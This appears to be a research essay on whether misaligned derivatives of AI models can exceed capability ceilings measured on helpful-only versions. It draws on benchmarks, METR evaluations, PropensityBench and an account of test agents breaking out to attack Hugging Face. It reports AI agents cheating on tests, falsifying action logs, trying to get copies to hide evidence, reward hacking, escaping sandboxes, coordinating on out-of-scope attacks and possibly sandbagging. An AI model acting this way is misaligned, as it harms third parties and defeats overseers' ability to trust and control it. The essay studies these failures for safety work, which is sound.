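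Coherence figures can mislead because researchers may choose which models to report. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, the models became both more misaligned and more incoherent as training went on, so the team selected the latest snapshot with less than 5% incoherent answers. This was sensible for studying misalignment, but it guaranteed that the reported models would have low incoherence. Longer training would have produced a more misaligned model that was probably worse at most tasks.

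The results of these four studies give no sign that misalignment by itself makes a model more skilled, but they offer little direct evidence about dangerous skills. None of the studies reports how a misaligned model and its parent compare on dangerous-capability tests. Domingues and colleagues did ask models about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but they measured how often the models gave harmful answers, not whether the answers would work. A model could also keep its scores on school mathematics and MMLU while becoming better or worse at a task as different as a two-day attack on a computer network.

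### When training adds a great deal

The premise that further training adds little capability fails when the training data teach the dangerous field. It can also fail when the data come from a stronger model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a stronger model's answers closed about 40% of the gap between the two models in a dangerous field. Such training doesn't always help, and OpenAI's attempt to teach gpt-oss from the forerunner of o3 hardly did. But a developer can't rule out a gain by testing only its own model, because part of the added ability comes from outside that model.

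General training can add dangerous skill as well. Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes its ability in that field to general improvement. Opus 5 nevertheless did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests also included Mythos 5, which has more ability in this particular field:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
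|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average capabilities shown, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Open-source software: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
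| Simulated multi-stage attacks: share solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Training can add capabilities it wasn't meant to teach. Anthropic did not set out to teach Opus 5 hacking, but it produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. A model organism's short training on concealment may not be aimed at hacking either, but it presumably adds less capability because there is much less of it. The premise that further training adds little capability therefore holds for misalignment training, but it would not hold for a long general training run that happened to leave a model misaligned.

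Mythos 5 is only slightly better than Opus 5 at finding flaws or making partial progress, but considerably better at turning flaws into working attacks. This is roughly what one would expect if training in a specific field mostly improved a model's performance on the hardest steps. The later Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests.

However, the comparison is uncontrolled, because the models may also differ in size, architecture and general training. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Mythos 5. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from training on cybersecurity, or whether Mythos 5 was trained on it at all.

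The advantage also disappeared on some longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran early snapshots of Opus 5 through three simulated attacks on whole networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one of these, an attack on a company network, in eight of ten attempts. The networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker may have less need to write difficult new exploits. A derivative with extra training in exploit writing could therefore far exceed its parent's ceiling on the Firefox test without being more dangerous to a badly protected company.

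## Whether a model's own goals change what it achieves on long tasks

The upper-bound argument also needs test tasks that cover what a harmful attack would involve. Most dangerous-capability tests last minutes or hours, while a serious attack might take days. On tasks that long, one model may achieve more than another because it is more skilled, uses its time better, or breaks rules that the other respects. Short tests mostly measure skill. A model's own goals would more plausibly affect its persistence and respect for rules than its skill, so results from long tasks are most useful when researchers can tell these causes apart.

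### A day of protein design

In Anthropic's 24-hour protein-design trial, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while Claude Opus 5, which had matched it on short biology tests, delivered 17 in one run and none in the other. The proteins had to bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the closely related GDF-11. Opus 5 stopped trying to avoid GDF-11 in the first run and produced no output for the last eight hours of the second. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in biology partly because of this trial.

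Both models had the same task, money and time, but Anthropic ran its early snapshot of Opus 5 at two effort settings, which control how much work a model puts in. Luck could also explain the result. If the two models were equally reliable and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run.

Two other tests, with eight attempts per model in each condition, help narrow down the cause. In one, models study measurements of RNA sequences, predict the results for other sequences and design new ones. With a two-hour limit, Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5. When Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and eight graded reports of an earlier model's attempts, Opus 5 did slightly worse on every measure but one. In the other test, models predict which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Models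 had up to 24 hours for this too, and Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5.

So a longer time limit alone doesn't make Opus 5 fall behind. The virus-shell test requires a single set of predictions, whereas in the protein campaign, a model has to decide what to do next and when its work is good enough. Opus 5 was persistent, but Anthropic found that it tended to build elaborate checks and then spend hours repairing them before it had any results to check.

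Rule-breaking doesn't seem to explain the difference either. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5's use inside the company, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, a rate comparable to Mythos 5's. In these attempts, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

The trial is a reason to distrust an upper bound based only on short tests, but it is not evidence that having its own goal would help a model. A version of Opus 5 with its own use for the proteins might spend even longer checking them.

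### When cheating counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

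METR scored the attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Every row uses the same model and the same attempts, so the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest entirely because of how rule-breaking is scored, not because of differences in skill or persistence. If we assume a constant failure rate, as Ord does, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon would complete a 40-hour task about 9% of the time, and a model with a 270-hour horizon about 90% of the time.

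METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

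If a developer published the usual score of 11.3 hours as Sol's ceiling on long tasks, Sol would exceed that ceiling whenever cheating worked, without any further training. Counting cheating as success would be misleading for some harms, since a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it could write the program. But a network intrusion does harm whether or not the model used the approved route. A developer that wants a ceiling for misaligned models should therefore report both the usual score and the score with cheating counted as success.

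### Willingness with skill held constant

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measured models' willingness to do dangerous work separately from their skill at it. It gave models simulated tools for such work in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying or spreading itself). The models didn't need to know how to do the work because the tools would do it.

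In each scenario, the model has a task and is told that either of two tools will complete it. One is safe, and the other is harmful and comes with an explicit warning about the consequences of using it. The safe tool always returns an error, so the model must either fail the task or cause harm. The researchers then add pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or the prospect of more autonomy. They combined 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tests.

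Models chose the harmful tool much more often under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score for choosing harmful tools (79.0%), and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. The tools' names also made a large difference. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tools had innocent-sounding names, although their functions and warnings stayed the same.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that a model's general capability is "largely decoupled from its safety propensity", so developers can't assume that a more capable model will behave more or less safely. Suppose one model could complete 80% of a set of harmful tasks but takes the harmful route only 10% of the time, while a weaker model could complete 50% but takes it 79% of the time. If skill and willingness are independent, the stronger model will complete 8% of the harmful tasks and the weaker one about 40%.

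Neither model in this example exceeds its upper bound. A helpful-only version of each should be willing to do the harm when a user asks, so a good test would set the upper bounds at 80% and 50%. Willingness could make an upper bound too low only if a misaligned model would use some method that the test rules out or that the helpful-only model declines to use.

The tests are simulations run on models from 2025 or earlier, some of which may have guessed that the tools were not real. They also can't show whether a model would find a harmful method by itself, because the researchers offer it one. But the central situation, in which the approved method keeps failing and a forbidden one is available, turned out to be realistic.

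### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block such work. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through an internal software service, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

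In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on Sol, the publicly released model, which was running with reduced safeguards. METR understands that the research model was neither a helpful-only model nor a model organism. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things, and did not plan to release it. The attack therefore came from models that became misaligned by accident, the case where the upper-bound argument is weakest.

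Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions. METR, which read the agents' private reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had already calculated the hidden strings, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method, so they wanted a way to fool it.

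The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method. An agent could have passed by submitting the string it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around an obstacle that did not exist, and by July 13 they had found no general way to do so. Their persistence brought them no closer to their goal and did a great deal of damage to someone else.

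The test score would not have shown most of this. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An agent that gave up on one of these tasks and an agent that spent the same time breaking into production servers could both score zero.

There may be errors in the other direction too. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited by the intended route, which is more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. If they are right, models may have received credit for about 70 or more tasks with no legitimate solution.

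METR's investigation has important limits. Its team had six days on site, could not run the research model and had to leave much of the analysis to Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR and OpenAI also seem to disagree about how much the agents tampered with the evidence. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases it found were small experiments, but testers depend on these records to learn how a model reached its score.

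### Skill, persistence or a goal

The research model's persistence may not explain why the two models behaved differently, even though they had similar scale and took the same test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first statement described the research model as "even more capable" than Sol, and models of similar size can differ considerably in skill. OpenAI had also trained the research model at a time when other agents were already misusing the same internal service, so it may have learned where to look.

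The 95% share is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. If 95% of all the agents used the research model, the two models were equally likely to join. A log search for agents that had already found the message board allows a rough comparison. It returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. If 95% and 5% of the 700 attackers came from these two groups, about 62% of the research model's agents joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. This is only weak evidence that the research model was more willing to join, because the shares are rounded and the agents started at different times with different budgets.

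OpenAI also found that participation could rise with the difficulty of the task and the amount of reasoning a model was allowed. A small, constant risk at each step would produce the same pattern, even if models did not become more reckless as they worked. If an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of trying something forbidden, it will do so in about 1% of 10-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. A tester who watched 20 of the short runs would have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing it.

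Some of the willingness to break rules came from training. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found that models had earned rewards for breaking rules. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. The same training may therefore have made the model both more persistent and less careful about rules, and nobody can separate the two effects afterwards.

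It is harder to say whether the agents had goals of their own. They mostly acted to pass the test, a goal OpenAI gave them, though they used methods OpenAI had forbidden. The best evidence of another goal is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. METR found that they joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

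These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Agents that recruited others looked for ones with little budget left, and told at least one that it had nothing to lose because it had already seen its hidden string and would fail anyway. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which could plausibly have made them inclined to help other agents. That inclination is very different from a secret plan that a model follows across many tasks.

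### What earlier tests had predicted

OpenAI already knew that Sol was dangerously good at hacking. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as having reached the "High" threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI published the card on July 9, when the agents were already exchanging messages. The attack is therefore poor evidence that capability tests had underestimated Sol's hacking skill.

In its June evaluation, METR also noted that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that in incidents OpenAI had shared, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this behaviour, because that suggested OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR published that assessment on June 26. OpenAI later reported that agents gained administrator access to the internal software service on the same day.

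OpenAI had earlier warnings of its own. On May 8, an agent that needed files it couldn't reach tried to get onto the internet through the service, and by May 26 other agents had succeeded. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the agents' message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Heavy use by agents then caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

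These warnings came from observing agents' behavior during training and testing, and a capability score would not have included them. Even so, the scale of the attack was hard to foresee. One of the investigators titled a post about it on Planned Obsolescence "The Hugging Face attack surprised me". Together, the agents achieved some results that METR doubts a single agent of similar ability could have achieved, even if it ran for a long time. A capability ceiling measured on isolated agents may therefore be too low for a group, even if the tests measured each agent's skill correctly.

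### Whether instructions could have done the same

Defenders of the upper bound can reply, as they do about persistence in general, that testers could have produced the same behaviour by asking for it. Some evidence supports them. OpenAI made the research model persistent through training, and testers with access to the weights could do the same to a helpful-only model without giving it a harmful goal.

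Many of the agents were also following instructions. One agent began organising the work on July 9 and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. METR examined 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this organiser. Because the sample is small, the true share could be about 15% to 50%. The agents may have treated these messages as instructions, and a helpful-only model would presumably follow similar instructions from a user.

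OpenAI later tested how instructions affect the behaviour. Using the system prompt and scaffold from its commercial coding product could reduce the tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting rather than coming from a fixed goal. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so they don't isolate the effect of the prompt. Evidence that an instruction can stop a model from breaking rules is also only indirect evidence that a more obedient model would break them as inventively if told to.

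The reply also has a practical problem. ExploitGym told agents to use only the specified flaw. To match a misaligned model, testers would have to tell a helpful-only model that it may use any means, and its response could be unpredictable, since some helpful-only models follow system prompts poorly. Testers would also need a realistic simulation of the world outside the sandbox, with other companies' servers, leaked passwords and other agents to talk to, because no developer can authorise a model to attack a real company. Without that simulation, the upper bound leaves out everything a model could achieve after it escapes.

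The incident is therefore strong evidence that scores on assigned tasks can miss what persistent, rule-breaking agents accomplish, but it does not show that a model needs a goal of its own to get the same results.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Researchers could settle the question by training three versions of a model from the same snapshot. The first would be an ordinary helpful-only model. The second would also have a harmful goal, such as secretly collecting passwords from every network it enters. The third would instead have a harmless goal, such as collecting old weather records. The first version would get extra training on neutral tasks so that all three received the same amount.

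Both goals must give the model a reason to succeed in the test. A model whose goal is to obtain weather records has no reason to try harder at a chemistry quiz, but it does have a reason to break into a simulated network that holds those records. Without this link between goal and task, finding no difference in performance would be weak evidence about the effect of motivation.

The researchers would first check that the three versions do equally well on tasks lasting a few minutes. They would then test them on tasks of two hours, eight hours and two days, giving each version the same tools, scaffold and amount of compute. Some tasks should be impossible to complete by the approved route, and the simulation should include systems that are off limits. The researchers should record separately what each model achieved, when it stopped working and which rules it broke. They should measure success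 by what happened in the simulated network, because a model's submitted answer may leave out most of what it did.

For a fair comparison, researchers should run the helpful-only version with ordinary instructions, with strong encouragement to continue, and with explicit permission to use any means inside the simulation. The misaligned version then has to beat the best of these results at each task length.

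| Result on the longest tasks | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The helpful-only version does at least as well as the other two | The bound holds for this model, and instructions can replace a goal |
| Both versions with goals do better than the helpful-only version, by similar amounts | The strict bound fails, but testers could raise the ceiling by training a harmless goal |
| Only the misaligned version does better | The bound fails, and the harmful goal itself is the likely cause |

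The last result would refute the bound most clearly if it were replicated on new tasks and the advantage did not appear on short ones. If the misaligned version did better only by breaking rules that the helpful-only version followed despite being allowed to break them, the bound would still fail in practice, but not because the misaligned version had more skill.

The quantity to measure is how much the misaligned version's advantage grows with the length of the task. If *M* and *H* are the success rates of the misaligned and helpful-only versions,

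growth in advantage = (*M* − *H* on long tasks) − (*M* − *H* on short tasks).

With *n* independent runs of each version at each length, and success rates near 50%, the standard error of this figure is about 1/√*n*. A hundred runs would give a standard error of 10 percentage points, so researchers would have a good chance of detecting growth only if it were about 28 points or more. Four hundred runs would lower that threshold to 14 points. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, many of which ran for days, so a leading developer would have the resources to run such an experiment.

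The runs have to be independent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared tools, passwords and plans, so statistically they are closer to one observation than to 700. Researchers could test groups as well as single agents, but each group would count as one run.

Safety may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The experiment needs a model that can work usefully for two days, and models that capable have already broken out of sandboxes while trying to pass a test. A weaker model would be safer to give a harmful goal, but it might fail every long task and leave nothing to compare.

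OpenAI's comparisons after the Hugging Face attack cover parts of this design. The company tested two models of similar scale, varied how long they could reason, and changed their instructions. But it did not train the models from a common snapshot for a controlled comparison, and it had no version with a harmless goal. Outside researchers can't add the missing parts using the same model because OpenAI has shut it down and restricted access to its weights.

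## What the bound is worth when the tested model is already dangerous

Even if experiments showed that no misaligned derivative ever outperforms the tested versions of its parent, they would support only a relative claim, "no more capable than the helpful-only version". "Too weak to do serious harm" is an absolute claim, and it also needs a low ceiling. If *D* is the derivative's score on a test, *C* is the measured ceiling and *T* is the score at which a model counts as dangerous, a developer needs both

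*D* ≤ *C* and *C* < *T*

to conclude that *D* < *T*. When Hubinger and colleagues defended model organisms in 2023, the best models were weak enough that the second condition hardly needed an argument. For the leading models of 2026, it fails in cybersecurity, and developers can no longer take it for granted in biology.

### Thresholds that models have reached

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest risk level, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

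On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led trials, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

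Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench. A perfect score is useless as an upper bound, because a derivative could become more skilled without scoring higher. OpenAI was concerned that the test was contaminated because its flaws had been published, so it built another from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. While taking that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as able to help with known weapons.

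Treating a model as CB-1 is partly a precaution, so it is weaker evidence of danger than Astra's working exploits. Anthropic used firmer language in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the filing as saying that the company's most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking such weapons. But companies have legal reasons to describe risks broadly in these filings, and the quoted passage gives no test results.

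OpenAI has since rated another model Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on November 5, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. OpenAI says the new model outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. A ceiling measured on Astra would therefore be too low for a model with specialist training, as the earlier evidence on training in a dangerous field suggests.

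Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Safeguards and a model's lack of inclination to do harm can each keep the risk from a dangerous model low, but deliberately training the model to be misaligned removes that lack of inclination.

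### Why small open models are different

Much of the published work on emergent misalignment uses openly available models with between a few billion and 70 billion parameters. For these models, both the relative and the absolute claim are easier to defend. Even the larger gpt-oss-120b, when maliciously fine-tuned, did not clearly outperform o3, which is below OpenAI's High threshold in biology and cybersecurity. If a researcher gives an 8-billion-parameter model a hidden goal and its score on a virology test somehow rises by ten points, the strict claim is false for that model, but the model is probably still too weak to help anyone make a weapon.

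Anyone can also download the parent model and repeat the training, so a university team that makes such a model organism gives attackers very little they didn't already have. The absolute claim needs rechecking as open models improve, because a model can be open at any level of capability.

Small models may not behave like large ones. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Researchers who want to know how a leading model would behave with a hidden goal therefore have a good reason to use a leading model, but the absolute claim is weakest for those models.

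### Equal capability and unequal risk

A helpful-only model usually needs a harmful user before it does serious harm. Such users exist. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". But a developer can keep its helpful-only model away from the public and check who uses it. A misaligned derivative may do harm without a harmful user, for example while a well-meaning employee is asking it to fix a bug.

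OpenAI treats these as separate routes to harm and plans safeguards for each. It notes that a model could take unauthorised actions during its development as well as after release, a risk that vetting customers does not address.

Anthropic's August report breaks down the risk from misalignment in a way that shows what the upper bound contributes. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, the report multiplies three quantities for each type of misalignment:

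risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of harm not prevented.

The upper bound limits the second quantity, since a model cannot do harm that is beyond its ability. It is unrelated to the first and only loosely related to the third.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A laboratory runs a helpful-only model and a misaligned derivative of it for 10,000 sessions each. The two models have the same ability, so a harmful attempt by either would succeed half the time if nobody stopped it. The helpful-only model makes an attempt only when a user asks, which happens in one session in 100,000. The derivative makes an attempt without being asked in one session in 1,000. The last column shows a small model with the same bad inclination as the derivative.

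| | Helpful-only model | Misaligned derivative | Misaligned small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful attempt per session | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that an attempt would succeed | 50% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Share of those successes that safeguards miss | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected harmful events in 10,000 sessions | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

The derivative is 100 times as dangerous as the helpful-only model, although it doesn't exceed the ceiling. The misaligned small model is one-fiftieth as dangerous as the obedient large one. A laboratory could lower its risk by changing either number, but it couldn't learn from the relative claim alone that the second and third columns differ.

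The safeguards might also work less well against the derivative. A user who asks for a weapon has to type the request, whereas a misaligned model could wait until it appears to be unmonitored. If safeguards missed half of the derivative's attempts instead of a tenth, the expected number of harmful events would rise from 0.5 to 2.5.

Measured propensities do vary this much. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built simulated tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests, and the more capable Astra never did. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from its predecessor's 32.1%, while its rate of attacking out-of-scope services fell from 5.51% to 0.07%. In Anthropic's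 weakened sandbox, according to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials at a rate of 39%, more than twelve times the rate for Mythos 5.2.

The newest models have higher capability ceilings but, in these tests, were much less inclined to overstep their limits. Misalignment training is meant to change a model's inclinations, so a derivative of Astra with a harmful goal would presumably keep the higher ceiling and lose the restraint. The comparison of Astra with Sol would then give no reassurance about that derivative.

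The size of these improvements also depends on the test. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a much smaller difference than 56% versus zero. Anthropic calls the frequencies in one of its audits a "rough ballpark", partly because it was deliberately searching for interesting failures. A laboratory that uses a propensity in a formula like the one above should therefore give it a wide range of values.

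### What a developer could do before training a misaligned model

A laboratory that wants to build a misaligned derivative could use the bound to decide whether the parent is weak enough. It would start with the measured ceiling for each dangerous field and add a margin for what the tests missed:

planning score = measured ceiling + allowance for the elicitation gap + allowance for new skill.

If the planning score is below the danger threshold, the laboratory can go ahead with ordinary precautions. If not, it should choose a weaker parent or protect the derivative as if it had crossed the threshold.

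In another invented example, suppose the threshold is 80% and the ceiling is 55%. The laboratory might add 16 points for the elicitation gap, roughly how much Astra could lower its score on a knowledge test when OpenAI told it to underperform, and three points for new skill. The planning score is then 74%, so the derivative passes. If the ceiling were 65%, the planning score would be 84% and the derivative would fail, even though the parent appears comfortably below the threshold.

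The allowance for the elicitation gap is the hardest to justify. The gap was only a few points for gpt-oss in cybersecurity but more than 30 for another model with a poor scaffold. Deliberate underperformance makes the allowance even less certain. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes two motives that Anthropic considers possible. A model may be reluctant to behave dishonestly in a test that calls for deception, or it may want to be deployed or to face less monitoring. A laboratory can reduce the first motive by training the model to cooperate, but it may not know that the second exists.

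Task length needs a separate allowance, which shouldn't be expressed in percentage points. Suppose the parent completes half of all eight-hour tasks, while the harm in question would take 48 hours. With a constant failure rate, the parent would succeed less than 2% of the time. If the derivative were more persistent and could complete half of all 32-hour tasks, a fourfold increase, its success rate on the 48-hour task would be about 35%. METR's estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of at least 24 depending on how METR scored cheating, and a 24-fold increase here would raise the success rate to 84%. No sensible margin covers a range from 2% to 84%, so a laboratory worried about multi-day attacks has to run tests of that length.

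After training, the laboratory should test the derivative itself with the same tools and new questions. A score above the planning score would show that the allowances were too small. A low score is less informative, because the derivative may have a reason to look weak that the helpful-only version usually lacks. The retest also comes after the risky step of creating the model. Training in short stages and testing after each one would at least give the laboratory a chance to stop early.

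Developers have published rules that work partly like this. OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, 25 days before announcing that it had. It paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of all agentic use. The early-warning threshold that METR discusses also leaves a margin between the first warning and the real danger. But both rules concern a model's capability in general, and neither sets a number of points to add before someone trains a misaligned derivative.

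A rule of this kind is only as good as its threshold, and a carefully calculated margin would be of little use if the developer could move *T* afterwards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report reworded its definitions, and the one for new biological weapons now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He also expects that if a leading laboratory's model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the laboratory would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

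Outsiders also have trouble checking the margin. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Someone checking a planning score would also need the test transcripts.

When the parent is already over the threshold, the calculation no longer helps, and safety depends on safeguards, which can fail for mundane reasons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article in The Next Web, reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months of contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million exchanges. The gap would hardly have mattered if the models had been weak.

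OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them internally. A deliberately misaligned model should fail that evaluation, so researchers would presumably need an exception and separate controls.

### Weak planning as a temporary safeguard

A developer can argue that a model with dangerous skills still plans too poorly to carry out a long, secret project. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concluded that the overall risk from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very low, although higher than for the models before it. It argued in part that evading Anthropic's internal monitoring would take more care and strategic competence than Mythos Preview usually displayed.

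Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* largely agrees with that judgement but expects the barrier to disappear soon. The post considers how a model with mostly good motives could become misaligned during use and spread the misalignment to other copies. One copy might pursue an ambitious goal after receiving an unusually ambitious task. It could then influence other copies through shared code or memory files, or by tampering with the servers that run them. A milder case has already happened on X, where xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" for a period.

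Redwood Research doubts two arguments that Anthropic might make once its models plan better. The first is that misalignment did not spread in earlier deployments. But the new models would be more capable, and greater capability is what would make spreading possible. The second is that a misaligned model would make clumsy attempts at bad moments and get caught. But a model without a good opportunity might not try at all.

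The post praises the Mythos Preview report for analysing this danger, an analysis it found missing from comparable documents by Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta. But it objects that Anthropic's overall assessment did not reflect this analysis. Anthropic's August report still relied partly on the same limit. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, one step of the report's argument is that current models are not capable enough to get everything right that a catastrophic plan would require.

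Redwood Research gives a forecast but no measurement of how fast planning is improving. The Hugging Face incident is evidence for both sides, since hundreds of agents worked together for days, but on an obstacle that did not exist. Still, the criticism is a serious challenge to the upper-bound argument. Once a model can write exploits for well-protected systems, the case that its misaligned derivative is harmless rests mainly on limits in its long-term planning, which is the ability that short capability tests measure worst.

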